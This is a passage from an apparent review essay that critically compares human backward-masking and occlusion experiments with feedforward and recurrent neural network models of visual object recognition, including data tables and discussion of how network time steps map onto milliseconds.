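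*A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (Serre, Oliva and Poggio, 2007) compared people with a model whose processing stages, based on the visual areas, passed signals only forwards. The model matched people who saw each picture only briefly, followed by a mask, at deciding whether it contained an animal. One would expect this if the mask had limited people to their first forward sweep of visual signals.

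The task had only two possible answers, however, and a model can match people's accuracy using a different process. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, suggest two explanations for the model's success. Detecting an animal may be easy enough to do in a single feedforward pass. Or people's answers may already depend on some feedback, because several studies have found recurrent effects as early as 100 to 150 ms after a picture appears. If the second explanation is right, the model matched people without sharing their process.

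### Masking degraded objects

Wyatte and colleagues expected feedback to matter most when a picture is of poor quality, because higher visual areas could then strengthen the weak signals in lower areas. A mask would interrupt this feedback, so they expected it to impair recognition of these pictures the most. They analysed data from 16 volunteers who sorted pictures into six categories: cannon, car, fish, gun, key and trumpet. Each picture appeared for 100 ms. On masked trials, a jumble of patches cut from the object pictures then replaced it for another 100 ms.

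Some pictures were fairly clear, with a few soft gray blobs over them. Others had many more blobs, or only a quarter of the normal contrast. The mask reduced accuracy even on the clear pictures, but it reduced accuracy more when the picture was heavily occluded (p = 0.03) or low in contrast (p < 0.001).

This pattern supports the hypothesis only weakly, because a mask can reduce accuracy more on hard pictures even if it acts on all pictures in the same way. The steep psychometric function from the invented example in the first section illustrates this. Suppose that a mask always removes as much evidence as 25 ms of viewing provides. Accuracy on an easy picture that starts at 100 ms on the curve drops only from 98% to 95%, because there was evidence to spare. Accuracy on a harder picture that starts at 75 ms drops from 95% to 69%.

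Wyatte and colleagues reply that the clear pictures were not at ceiling, since the mask reduced accuracy on them. They add that their theory predicts such a ceiling, because the brain finishes recognising a clear picture before the mask arrives. This explanation may be right, but the example above produces the same pattern without any feedback.

Their computer model supports the theory more directly, and unlike the networks in the usual design, it was shown a mask. The model has layers that correspond to successive visual areas, and feedback supplies 10 to 20% of the input to each layer that receives it. The researchers presented a degraded picture, let the model run for some number of time steps, replaced the picture with a mask, and read the answer at step 50. The model reproduced the human pattern best when the mask arrived at step 25, a number they chose to fit the data.

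The model's activity shows how feedback could make a mask more disruptive when more of the picture is covered. When blobs covered 20% of the picture, the higher layers had settled on the right category by step 20, and a mask at that point did not change it. When blobs covered 50%, the higher layers were only beginning to strengthen the lower ones at step 20, and the mask stopped the process. With the feedback connections set to zero, activity levelled off soon after the first responses, and extra time no longer helped.

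This last test shows that the model depended on its feedback, but not that a network without feedback would fail. The researchers disabled the feedback connections in a model that had learned to use them, and a network that learned the task without feedback might have found another solution. The experiment also didn't rule out a feedforward account in which signals from the mask travel faster than those from the target and inhibit them. Wyatte and colleagues consider that account unlikely because they see little neural evidence for such inhibition.

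### Objects on cluttered backgrounds

A group in Amsterdam later used the more common design, in which people see masks and networks see still pictures. *On the necessity of recurrent processing during object recognition* (Seijdel, Loke and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) and *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks' ability to capture recurrent processing* (Loke, Seijdel and colleagues, 2022) use human data from the same experiment.

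Sixty-two people sorted pictures into birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases, though the researchers lost a few of the data sets to technical problems. The researchers had cut 120 objects out of photographs and pasted each one onto four backgrounds. One background was plain gray, and the other three were scrambled scenes of low, medium and high complexity with no recognisable shapes. Every participant saw each of the resulting 480 pictures once with a mask and once without.

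Each picture appeared for 34 ms. On masked trials, five scrambled patterns followed it for 100 ms each, so the SOA was 34 ms and the mask lasted half a second. The researchers call this a dynamic mask because its pattern keeps changing.

The mask impaired recognition more when the background was more complex. Seijdel and colleagues found this in 40 participants, whose data they used to plan their analysis, and again in 20 others, whose data they had set aside to check the result. They propose that one feedforward sweep is enough to recognize an object on a plain background, because the object doesn't need to be separated from its surroundings, while a cluttered background requires recurrent processing to work out which edges belong to the object.

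The ceiling problem is worse here than in the experiment by Wyatte and colleagues. Without a mask, participants were right on 96 to 97% of trials, so any differences in difficulty between the backgrounds hardly affected their scores. Seijdel and colleagues say the behavioural result therefore does not show that reduced recurrent processing was the cause. Blending could also explain the result, because the masks and the complex backgrounds were both scrambled images, and a mask that merged with the picture would have added clutter to an already cluttered one.

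In scalp recordings, neither the mask nor background complexity affected activity over the visual areas between 92 and 115 ms. Complexity first affected this activity between 120 and 217 ms, which is late enough for feedback. But the mask did not significantly change the effect of complexity until 221 to 275 ms. If the earlier differences came from recurrent processing that the mask disrupts, the mask should have altered them as they occurred. The test used only 19 people, so it may have missed a small change.

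Seijdel and colleagues then showed the same 480 pictures, without masks, to two families of networks. The CORnets are small networks designed to resemble the visual system. CORnet-Z is feedforward, while CORnet-S has recurrent connections as well as skip connections, which carry a signal past some layers. The ResNets are feedforward networks of various depths, each named for its number of layers. The researchers trained ten copies of every network on the five categories.

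Complex backgrounds reduced accuracy more in every copy of CORnet-Z than in any copy of CORnet-S. ResNet-10 also lost more accuracy than the deeper ResNet-34, almost as consistently. Seijdel and colleagues take both results as support for the importance of recurrence. But ResNet-34 has no recurrent connections, so the second result shows that a network with enough layers can overcome clutter without them. That result supports a claim about recurrence only if extra layers can do what recurrence does.

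### Depth as a stand-in for recurrence

The argument for this substitution comes from Liao and Poggio, whose 2016 paper both Amsterdam studies cite. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds something to its input and passes on the sum. If h is the activity that enters block k, the block computes

h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(h_k)

where F_k is the transformation that block k has learned. If every block used the same F, the ResNet would be an unrolled recurrent network, and its depth would correspond to the number of time steps.

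The ResNets in these studies do not meet the condition, because each block learns its own weights. The equivalence is therefore only an analogy, and a deeper ResNet also has more learnable weights. Loke and colleagues describe ResNets as feedforward networks that approximate one simple kind of recurrence, repeatedly adding excitation in response to a still image. The approximation leaves out inhibition, as well as signals from higher areas that multiply the activity of lower ones.

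Loke and colleagues trained ResNets of five depths, ten of each, starting from different random weights. ResNet-34 scored close to 100% on every background, like people who saw no mask. ResNet-10 did worse on medium- and high-complexity backgrounds than on low-complexity ones, roughly like people who saw a mask. The two shallowest networks did poorly on all backgrounds. The researchers conclude that people perform like a deep network without masking and like a shallower one with it.

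Loke and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to test whether the networks' internal activity resembled the brain's. In this method, researchers measure how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli and put the results in a table. They can then compare a brain's table with a network's, even though they can't directly compare voltages with the activity of artificial units. Loke and colleagues averaged across the pictures of each category on each background, which left 20 kinds of stimulus, or 190 pairs. They made one table for every few milliseconds of the scalp recording and one for every layer of a network, then calculated how much of the variation in each brain table the network's tables could explain. They tested each fit on people and pictures that they had not used to make it.

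They expected networks of all depths to explain masked recordings equally well, because the mask would have removed the recurrent activity that only deep networks approximate. They also expected deeper networks to explain unmasked recordings better. The unmasked results matched this prediction, with ResNet-10, 18 and 34 explaining more than ResNet-4 and 6 throughout the period from 90 to 250 ms.

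The first prediction mostly failed. The deeper networks were also ahead on masked trials, from about 90 to 122 ms and again from about 174 to 237 ms, and the effect of depth lost significance only between those periods. The abstract says that the deeper networks' rise in explained variance, which peaked near 200 ms, occurred only on unmasked trials, and Loke and colleagues kept that statement in the journal version. But the detailed results show a smaller and briefer advantage under masking.

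Every network explained unmasked recordings better than masked ones. This difference first became significant at about 98 ms and was largest at about 200 ms:

| Network | Accuracy on the four backgrounds | First difference between masked and unmasked fit | Layer after which the fit stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-4 | Poor on all | 122 ms | 3 |
| ResNet-6 | Poor on all | 118 ms | 5 |
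| ResNet-10 | Worse on medium and high complexity than on low | 102 ms | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | No significant differences | 98 ms | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | Near 100% on all | 102 ms | 9 |

Loke and colleagues infer that brain activity is purely feedforward until about 98 ms and increasingly recurrent afterwards. The mask itself could also explain their result. It appeared 34 ms after the picture, so at 98 ms it had been on the screen for 64 ms, which is about how long a picture takes to produce a measurable response over the visual areas. From then on, the recordings would have included the brain's response to the mask as well as to the object. A network that never received the mask could not predict that response, so its fit would have fallen even if the mask had left all recurrent processing intact.

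The researchers also point out that the difference between masked and unmasked trials was larger for deeper networks, and they interpret this as a sign that these networks capture more recurrent processing. But the deeper networks also explained more variance in the unmasked trials. If a mask cut every network's explained variance by 40%, a network that started at 30% would lose 12 percentage points, while one that started at 20% would lose 8.

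The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that extra layers stand in for recurrence. In the three deeper networks, the first half of the layers accounted for all of the fit to the brain recordings, and layers three to five contributed at least half of it. The later layers presumably help ResNet-34 cope with clutter, but they added nothing to its fit. ResNet-34 recognised the objects much better than ResNet-10 did, but it fit the recordings only slightly better, and only briefly.

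Even the best networks remained far below the noise ceiling, an estimate of how much any model could explain given that recordings differ from person to person. Loke and colleagues conclude that ResNets capture part of the brain's recurrent processing, and that better models will need other kinds, such as inhibition. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation: deeper networks learn better early layers, which resemble the visual system whether or not it is using recurrent processing.

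### Early and late masks in the scanner

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) dealt better with the mask's own contribution to the recordings by using a mask in both conditions. People saw 24 everyday objects for 17 ms each, and a mask of rapidly changing textures followed either 17 ms or 600 ms after the object disappeared. The early mask had an SOA of 34 ms, as in Amsterdam. The late mask kept the total stimulation the same but appeared too late to affect most of the processing of the object.

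The researchers recorded scalp voltages from 31 people and scanned 27 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity precisely but times it poorly. They then trained classifiers to tell from the brain data which object a person had seen. They paired objects and masks at random, so a classifier could not use the response to the mask to identify the object.

With either mask, the object's identity could be decoded from the scalp recordings starting at about 70 ms. The late mask gave an advantage from 110 ms, which peaked at 230 ms. In a stricter test, a classifier was trained on trials with one mask and tested on trials with the other. From 120 ms onwards, it did much worse than a classifier trained and tested with the same mask, and the gap was largest at about 200 ms.

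Xie and colleagues use this test to answer the objection that an early mask only makes the recordings noisier. The early-mask recordings still contained enough information to identify objects, but in different patterns. Patterns also lasted longer when the mask was late, since a classifier trained at one moment succeeded over a wider range of other moments. The researchers combined the two kinds of recording to estimate that the mask affected the early visual cortex at about 100 ms and the lateral occipital complex, a higher area that responds to objects, at about 175 and 300 ms.

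Xie and colleagues also compared the brain with AlexNet, using the network's layers as a scale of complexity. Layers near the input respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones respond to features closer to whole objects. The early visual cortex most resembled the second of AlexNet's eight layers, whether the mask came early or late. The lateral occipital complex most resembled the fourth layer with the early mask and the eighth with the late one. This shift was moderate in size and just significant (p = 0.039), and a second network, ResNet50, gave the same overall pattern.

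This comparison does not require depth to imitate recurrence, because it measures both conditions against the same network. Its result also differs from that of Loke and colleagues, who found that late layers contributed nothing. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In the scalp recordings, Xie and colleagues found the largest differences in the middle and late layers between about 300 and 500 ms, whereas Loke and colleagues compared their networks only up to 250 ms.

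The study makes a good case that an early mask changes how the visual areas represent an object. It is less clear that the mask does this by disrupting recurrent processing. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation assumes it does, and they cite many studies in support. But a mask that partly merged with the object would also change the patterns and hinder transfer from one condition to the other. They also note that attention could explain the later effect in the lateral occipital complex. Their scans did not cover the frontal areas that matter to workspace theory.

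The effect at 300 ms comes at about the time the P3 distinguished seen from unseen digits in Del Cul and colleagues' experiment. The two may not be related, because most of Xie and colleagues' participants could recognise the masked objects. Asked which of two objects they had just seen, participants were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. Xie and colleagues did not compare correct trials with errors, so they could not say whether the changes in the brain affected recognition.

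### One brain, several networks

Masked and unmasked people are the same people, with the same neural connections, whereas ResNet-10 and ResNet-34 are separate networks that were trained separately. ResNet-10 learned to give the best answer it could with ten layers, while a mask interrupts a process that the brain normally completes. A closer analogy would be to stop ResNet-34 partway and read out an answer there. Its accuracy might be far lower than ResNet-10's, because ordinary training doesn't prepare the middle layers to give an answer. With many networks to choose from, it is also fairly easy to find one that resembles masked people and another that resembles unmasked people.

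The number of layers is a poor substitute for time because a layer has no duration, so the difference between 10 and 34 layers cannot be converted into an SOA. The human experiments also varied time very little. Wyatte and colleagues and the Amsterdam group each used one SOA, and Xie and colleagues used two that were more than half a second apart. Estimating a threshold and slope takes several SOAs around the point where performance changes. The studies can therefore show that masked people and shallow networks both have trouble with clutter, but not whether recognition falls as sharply in networks as in people. Participants identified objects or detected repetitions but did not rate visibility, so any match concerns forced-choice accuracy.

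Leaving out the mask also removes a possible cause of error. A shallow network shown a still picture does too little processing, but all its evidence comes from the target. A masked person also receives evidence from the mask, which was enough to cause wrong choices in the mouse experiments. To tell whether masked people fail because processing stops too soon or because the mask adds misleading evidence, researchers need a network that runs over time and receives a mask before it finishes.

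## Showing the mask to a recurrent network

An ordinary feedforward classifier computes its answer from a single image. If x_t is the image at moment t, the network's output is

y_t = F(x_t)

where F stands for all the layers together. Suppose a target appears at moment 1 and a mask at moment 2. The network gives one answer for the target and another for the mask. The mask comes too late to change the first answer, and the second answer depends on the mask alone. A researcher who reads the first answer finds no masking, and one who reads the second finds no trace of the target. The SOA makes no difference in either case, so the network has no masking curve to compare with the human one.

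### How target and mask can meet

Slowing the network down so that each layer takes one time step does not solve this problem. The mask follows the target through the layers, and the two are never in the same layer at the same time. When the target reaches the third layer, for example, a mask that started one step later is in the second.

The simplest way to show a network both the target and the mask is to average all the frames within a time window and give it the result. In a 100 ms window that starts with the target, a mask that begins at 30 ms fills 70% of the window and one that begins at 80 ms fills 20%, so a longer SOA leaves a clearer picture of the target. This is masking by blending, and is equivalent to testing the network on noisy still pictures. Averaging also ignores order, so a mask shown before the target would do as much harm as the same mask shown after it.

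Many networks for video take in several frames at once but keep them separate until later layers combine them. The mask then competes with the target without covering it. How much the mask impairs recognition depends on training, because a network can learn to pick out the frame that contains an object and ignore the others. The same applies to transformers, networks in which each part of the input can draw on every other part, if they receive all the frames together. In both cases the whole sequence is available from the start, so the mask cannot interrupt the processing of the target.

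A recurrent network carries its state forward from one time step to the next:

h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

Here W holds the weights of the loop and U the weights of the incoming image. When a mask replaces the target, it interrupts processing by ending the target's input, so only the loop can sustain the target's activity. The mask also competes with the target, because its input pushes the network's state in another direction. A blank screen ends the target's input but adds little of its own, so it serves as the comparison, as the gray screen does in experiments with people.

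The amount of masking also depends on which time steps the researcher reads the answer from, since a recurrent network can give one at every step. If the researcher takes the strongest answer from the whole trial, a mask can stop the evidence from growing but cannot erase what the network has already produced. A mask can erase that earlier evidence if the researcher reads only the final state. People usually respond after the mask, and either rule could describe how they choose their answer.

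### Masking fragments of objects in people

Tang and colleagues showed people and a recurrent network the same partial objects and the same noise mask. The main experiment tested 21 people, who would have been right 20% of the time by guessing. Without a mask, they were right 80% of the time when about 35% of an object was visible and 59% when about 10% was visible. Shortening the exposure from 150 to 25 ms reduced their accuracy only slightly.

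With the mask, accuracy on partial objects fell much further, and the mask had an effect at SOAs of up to 100 ms. Accuracy on whole objects fell only at the shortest SOAs. The pattern was similar for 15 people who saw objects behind a black surface and for 23 people who saw unfamiliar shapes. The second group had never seen those shapes partly hidden, so the ability to recognize partly hidden objects does not depend on practice with each category.

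An earlier study had suggested why partial objects might be more vulnerable to masking. Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014), in *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 18 people with epilepsy. Signals that distinguished object categories appeared about 100 ms later for partial objects than for whole ones. Lower contrast could explain part of this delay, but roughly 70 to 90 ms of it remained when whole and partial objects had the same contrast. A mask at about 75 ms impaired recognition of partial objects but not whole ones.

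These results are open to the ceiling objection, because people recognised whole objects almost perfectly and had more evidence than they needed. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured masking image by image. They plotted accuracy against SOA for each of 650 partial images, using answers from 33 people, and defined a masking index as one minus the area under the curve. The index is 0 if the mask has no effect and 0.8 if people are at chance at every SOA. They then compared each image's index with how late the brain's response to that image had peaked in the earlier recordings.

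Images that produced later responses were more vulnerable to the mask (r = 0.37), even after the researchers controlled for how hard each image was. This is better evidence than the average difference between whole and partial objects, because difficulty alone does not explain it. But the correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation and comes from two electrodes, and the brain recordings and masking data came from different people. A late response could reflect recurrent processing or a weak signal that took longer to build up.

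### An attractor network with a mask

The network in this study was AlexNet with a loop added to the layer just before the readout, called fc7. The loop was a Hopfield network, which stores patterns of activity as attractors. An attractor is a state that the network's own rule leaves unchanged and towards which it pulls nearby states. Tang and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded the activity that whole objects produced in fc7 and set the loop's weights W so that each object became an attractor.
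2. They showed AlexNet a partial object and rounded the resulting fc7 activity to two values, which gave the starting state h_0.
3. They updated the state with the rule h_t = satlins(W h_{t−1}). The function satlins leaves values between −1 and 1 as they are and cuts off anything beyond those limits.
4. They stopped when no unit changed sign between one time step and the next, and a classifier trained on whole objects read the category from the final state.

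Under this rule, the picture provides no further input after it sets the starting state. The loop keeps processing what it has already received, as a brain must when a picture has left the screen.

A toy version with four units shows how a mask can disrupt such a network. Let the stored object be p = (1, 1, −1, 1), and let W = ½ppᵀ, so each update takes the dot product of the state with p and multiplies p by half the result. Hiding part of the object flips the last unit, so the starting state is (1, 1, −1, −1). Its dot product with p is 2, so the network restores p in one step. If a mask flips the first unit before that step, the state becomes (−1, 1, −1, −1), the dot product is 0, and every unit goes to zero, so the object is lost. If the same mask arrives one step later, the state becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1), the dot product is 2, and the network restores p.

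The full network classified 57% of partial objects correctly without a mask. To add a mask, Tang and colleagues passed the noise pattern from the human experiment through AlexNet and fed the resulting activity into the loop after a chosen number of steps. They read the category from the mixture of object and mask. Accuracy was 37% at an SOA of two steps and 58% at 256 steps, no worse than without a mask.

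Those two values do not show how sharply performance falls between them. However, Tang and colleagues also report that the network's performance levelled off at around 10 to 20 time steps, so most of the change happened in a small part of the range. The drop looks sudden on a linear axis from 0 to 256, but it is fairly gradual in proportional terms. The network needed five to ten times as many steps to get from 37% to its best level, whereas most of the change in people's reports of masked digits happened as the SOA doubled.

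The Weibull shape parameter b, which measures steepness, leads to a similar conclusion. If accuracy starts at chance and has completed 95% of its climb by step 10 or 20, b lies between about 0.7 and 1. If a mask at step zero would instead leave the network at 35% accuracy, b lies between about 1.5 and 2.2. Both ranges describe a more gradual climb than that of the steep observer in the first section's invented example, who had b = 3. These are rough estimates, and a proper comparison would fit the network's accuracy at every SOA and people's accuracy on the same images.

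A gradual average can also hide sudden changes on individual images. In the toy network, a single step makes the difference between recovering the object and losing it. If different images need different numbers of steps, their jumps average out to a smooth curve. The human average can hide jumps in the same way, since some images were much more vulnerable to the mask than others.

The network shows that a mask can cause errors by disturbing recurrent processing before it has finished. Tang and colleagues do not claim that recognising partial objects requires recurrence, and their results do not establish it. They call their network a proof of principle, with one recurrent loop in a single layer, whereas the visual cortex has recurrent connections throughout.

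### Rapid streams of images

In everyday vision, one image follows another without the brain being reset in between. Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, tested recurrent networks on rapid streams of photographs, in which each picture masks the one before it. They compared the networks with 36 people who read the name of a category, such as "flowers", watched a stream and said whether a matching picture had appeared. Each picture lasted 13, 40, 80 or 160 ms, and three quarters of the streams contained a target.

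Sörensen and colleagues started from BLnet, a recurrent network with lateral connections. BLnet normally resets its state before each image, but they made a version called BLnext that keeps its state when the image changes. They varied how long they showed it each image by changing the number of time steps. For comparison, they also tested BLnet and two feedforward networks, one with as many learnable weights as BLnet.

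The networks had not learned most of the categories in the human task, so Sörensen and colleagues collected example pictures of each category online and averaged the network's outputs for them to make a prototype. They measured how closely the network's output resembled the prototype at each time step and took the highest value as the evidence that the stream contained a target. They then compared streams with and without a target to calculate a sensitivity, d′, on the same scale as the human one.

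The networks that treated every image separately outperformed people at 13, 40 and 80 ms per image, and BLnet did better after a single time step than people did at 80 ms. This is expected, because one image cannot interfere with another in these networks. BLnext improved as it received more steps per image. Its sensitivity covered the human range from 13 to 80 ms but did not reach human performance at 160 ms.

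Sensitivity rose gradually with duration in both people and BLnext. The task differs from judging a single masked digit, so this result does not contradict the sharp threshold near 50 ms. Photographs may also be weak masks. Sörensen and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which people no longer did better than chance at 13 ms once geometric patterns and textures replaced the surrounding photographs.

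The study also compared people and networks trial by trial. For each duration at which people saw the pictures, the researchers found the number of time steps at which a network's evidence best predicted how often people reported a target. This number increased with duration in BLnext but not in BLnet. Carrying the state from one picture to the next therefore made the network's relation between duration and processing more human, although both networks predicted people's answers about equally well overall.

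A network that carries information forward must also discard it, or old pictures will obscure new ones. In a separate test with streams of six pictures, BLnext performed only slightly above chance when each picture lasted one step. Sörensen and colleagues improved its performance by adding adaptation, which reduces a unit's response if that unit has recently been active. Adaptation weakens the traces of earlier pictures and makes a new one stand out. Two forms of adaptation helped with fast streams, but only the form whose suppression followed a power law also kept performance high when the pictures lasted longer.

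### After the target disappears

In the thesis chapter *Lateral recurrence supports dynamic object recognition*, Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues studied backward masking itself. They built a more accurate network, BLresnet34, by turning half of the processing in each block of a ResNet into a loop. It has no connections from later layers back to earlier ones. They trained it to classify photographs over eight time steps, and its accuracy rose from 38% after the first step to 72% after the last.

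On the image streams, BLresnet34 reached the human level at 160 ms, where BLnext had failed, but it outperformed people at 13 ms. A smaller version, BLresnet18, matched people from 13 to 80 ms and fell just short at 160 ms.

For the masking test, Sörensen and colleagues used the Amsterdam group's objects on plain and cluttered backgrounds. They first showed the networks unmasked pictures and read an answer at each step. After only a few steps, BLresnet34 did worse on more complex backgrounds, as people do when the pictures are masked. After more steps, the difference disappeared, as it does for people when the pictures are unmasked. This improves on comparing a shallow ResNet with a deep one, because one network with the same weights produced both patterns.

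Three other recurrent networks did not show this change, so recurrence alone is not enough to produce it. They improved by similar amounts on all backgrounds, and some still had trouble with clutter at the end. Sörensen and colleagues argue that the pattern requires a network that can recognise simple pictures within a few steps. That makes sense, but part of the effect could then arise because such a network has little room to improve on plain backgrounds.

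The researchers then gave BLresnet34 a mask. They showed it each of 120 pictures for two or eight time steps, with or without a mask afterwards, and tracked how strongly it predicted the right category:

| Duration of the target | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | The prediction strengthened for one more step, then weakened | The prediction weakened at once |
| 8 steps | The prediction weakened once the target ended | The prediction weakened more quickly |

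The mask impaired the network's recognition, especially when the target was brief. As in people, the effect also depended on the picture, since the network reached strong predictions sooner for objects on plain backgrounds. Lateral connections within each layer were enough to produce these effects, so backward masking in a network does not require feedback from higher layers.

Without a mask, BLresnet34 differed clearly from people. After a target shown for two steps, the network improved for only one step and then began to lose the object. People who saw a picture for 34 ms without a mask performed like a network that had been shown it for more than five steps. They must have kept extracting information after the picture disappeared, or retained it well enough to answer later, and the network could do neither for long.

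The network's predictions faded even on unmasked trials, which weakens the match between its masking effect and the human one. In people, a mask removes a long period of further processing, but the network had little such processing to remove. Persistence after the input ends is also one of the marks of access-like dynamics, so an accuracy score alone would not have shown this important difference.

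Sörensen and colleagues suggest that the network lacks feedback from higher layers, which might strengthen and stabilise its activity, but they did not add such feedback to test this. Another explanation is that the network was trained on still pictures that remained in view for all eight steps, so its training never required it to retain an object that had disappeared. The researchers propose training on changing sequences next, and doing so without adding feedback would show which explanation is right.

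The attractors in Tang and colleagues' network, by contrast, hold an object indefinitely because the loop needs no further input. But the researchers showed it only one object at a time, and a network that keeps representing an old object may be slow to register a new one. People can keep a briefly flashed object in mind while still noticing new pictures in a rapid stream, but none of these experiments showed that a single network can do both.

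### Turning time steps into milliseconds

To put human and network SOAs on one axis, a researcher has to decide how many milliseconds a time step represents, and nothing in the network dictates the answer. In the comparison plot for their masking experiment, Tang and colleagues assigned 25 ms to zero steps and 150 ms to 256 steps and spaced the rest evenly in between. Sörensen and colleagues instead looked for the number of steps at which a network behaved most like people at a given duration. The results imply very different values for a step:

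| Network | Basis for the match | Steps | Human duration | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with attractors | Ends of the two SOA ranges | 256 | 125 ms | 0.5 |
| BLnext | Answers on individual trials | 6 | 13 ms | 2.2 |
| BLnext with power-law adaptation | Answers on individual trials | 2 | 13 ms | 6.5 |
| BLnext with power-law adaptation | Overall sensitivity | 2 | About 40 ms | About 20 |

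The last two rows describe the same network. With two steps per image, it best predicted which trials people found easy or hard at 13 ms, but its overall sensitivity was closer to people's at 40 ms. Sörensen and colleagues point out that the two measures capture different things. One network can therefore have two time scales that differ by a factor of three.

The choice of how to convert time steps to milliseconds can change how similar two curves look. On Tang and colleagues' scale, the network's performance levels off after 10 to 20 steps, which corresponds to an SOA of 30 to 35 ms, but the mask still impaired people at 100 ms. Brain responses to partial objects are delayed by about 50 ms. If 10 to 20 steps represented that delay, each step would last 2.5 to 5 ms, and the network's timing would match people's much better. Tang and colleagues' scale also starts at 25 ms rather than zero,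 so the conversion changes b as well as the threshold.

Claims about late processing depend even more on how network steps are converted to milliseconds. In the digit experiment, brain activity on seen and unseen trials diverged at about 270 ms. For BLnext with adaptation, that would be about step 42 on one time scale and step 14 on the other. BLnext inherited its weights from BLnet, which learned to classify pictures in only eight steps. A mask that harms such a network at step 3 has disrupted its later steps, but there is no independent reason to match those steps to the late activity in people rather than to local feedback at 100 or 200 ms.

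A further difficulty is that one step in BLnext and BLresnet34 carries the image through every layer, like a complete feedforward sweep. A sweep through the visual areas of the brain takes many tens of milliseconds, far longer than any value in the table. Sörensen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks lack realistic delays between layers and suggest adding them.

Researchers can test whether more network steps correspond to longer viewing times without converting steps into time. Tang and colleagues found that their network's successes and failures on individual objects resembled people's at short SOAs when it ran for few steps, and people's at long SOAs when it ran for many. Similarly, the best-fitting number of steps for BLnext increased with the duration of the pictures. Both results support the idea that longer viewing gives people more of the kind of processing that extra steps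 give a network, but they don't establish when that processing happens in the brain.

Reaction times are another, less reliable test of order. Sörensen and colleagues used data from 20 people who judged whether objects were animate, and let each network respond once its output was certain enough. BLnet tended to take longer on pictures that people were slow to judge, with a correlation of just over 0.2. A retrained version of the same network showed no correlation. It solved the task almost perfectly within the first few steps, which left hardly any variation in its response times to compare with people's.

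A stricter approach would set the conversion from steps to milliseconds on one task and use it to predict another. BLresnet34 shows how this can fail. On image streams, it was more sensitive than people at 13 ms per picture even with very few steps, which suggests that a step corresponds to at least 13 ms. In the masking task, for people, seeing an unmasked picture for 34 ms was equivalent to more than five steps, which makes a step less than 7 ms. The conflict probably arises because people keep processing a picture after it disappears if nothing replaces it, so display time is a poor measure of processing time.

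## Recognising objects that are partly hidden

Researchers who compare backward masking in people and networks have to guess how many milliseconds a network's time step represents. Hiding part of an object avoids this guess, because a person and a network can both be shown the same 30% of a bus. Experimenters can test directly whether accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly as less of the object is visible, and whether recurrence makes it fall more slowly. Tang and colleagues' attractor network recognised many partial objects, but this does not show that a feedforward network would fail.

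### Deletion, occlusion and clutter

An experimenter can delete parts of an object, leaving plain background in their place, or cover them with a visible occluder. Background clutter leaves the whole object in view but makes its outline hard to find. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) argue that deletion and occlusion are different problems for the visual system. Only an occluder gives a clue that something lies in front of the missing parts. They cite experiments by Johnson and Olshausen in which people responded differently to the two, and scalp recordings began to differ about 130 ms after the picture appeared.

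In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested deletion, occlusion and clutter in an online study of 231 people, 13 of whom they excluded for low accuracy. Each picture appeared for 50 ms and showed an object from one of eight categories, such as cat, bus or banana. A blank screen or a noise mask lasting 300 ms followed.

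The researchers altered the pictures in 16 ways. They hid 40% or 80% of the object by deleting parts of it, covering parts with black blobs, or placing a black surface with holes over it. The deleted parts, blobs and holes were either few and large or many and small, which made 12 conditions. The other four were two levels of background clutter and two kinds of scrambling, one that disrupted coarse detail and one that disrupted fine detail.

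Pictures with the same proportion of the object hidden could differ in difficulty. When many small blobs covered 80% of an object, people coped fairly well. They did much worse when a surface with many small holes hid the same 80%, and this was one of the two conditions in which they responded most slowly and the mask impaired their performance most. The networks did unexpectedly badly with the blobs and unexpectedly well with the holes. Maniquet and colleagues suggest that the sudden appearance of a large black area distracted people, since the pictures with holes contained about 301,000 black pixels on average and those with blobs about 137,000. The networks were given still pictures, which don't appear suddenly. Visible area can therefore be used to compare people and networks only if the objects are hidden in the same way, and even then an occluder may affect people in ways unrelated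 to the missing parts.

### Early evidence for recurrence

The case for recurrence once looked strong. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise computer-generated digits under "debris", fragments of other digits scattered over the target. Fragments are a harder test than blank patches, because they contain features of the wrong answers. In a second task, several whole digits overlapped and the network had to name all of them. (Spoerer and colleagues call this "digit clutter", but the digits occlude one another, so it is a form of occlusion.)

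All the networks had two hidden layers. The feedforward networks made a single pass, and the recurrent ones ran for four time steps. Because loops add weights, the researchers also built two larger feedforward networks for comparison. B-F had more features in each layer, and B-K had larger filters, so that each unit received input from a wider area. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of errors:

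| Network | Loops | Learnable parameters | 10 fragments | 30 fragments | 50 fragments | Five overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | None | 9,898 | 6.2 | 40.7 | 75.6 | 19.6 |
| B-F | None | 38,218 | 4.2 | 31.2 | 68.5 | 16.5 |
| B-K | None | 26,794 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 29.6 | 14.0 |
| BT | Top-down | 19,114 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| BL | Lateral | 28,330 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| BLT | Both | 37,546 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |

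Under debris, every recurrent network made fewer errors than every feedforward one, and its errors increased more slowly as the number of fragments grew. The most informative comparison is with B-K, which misclassified only 0.3% of digits without debris but made two to three times as many errors as the recurrent networks under heavy debris. The apparent failure of B, the smallest network, is less useful as evidence about debris. After training on heavy debris, it also misclassified 79% of digits without debris, so it had never learned the digits.

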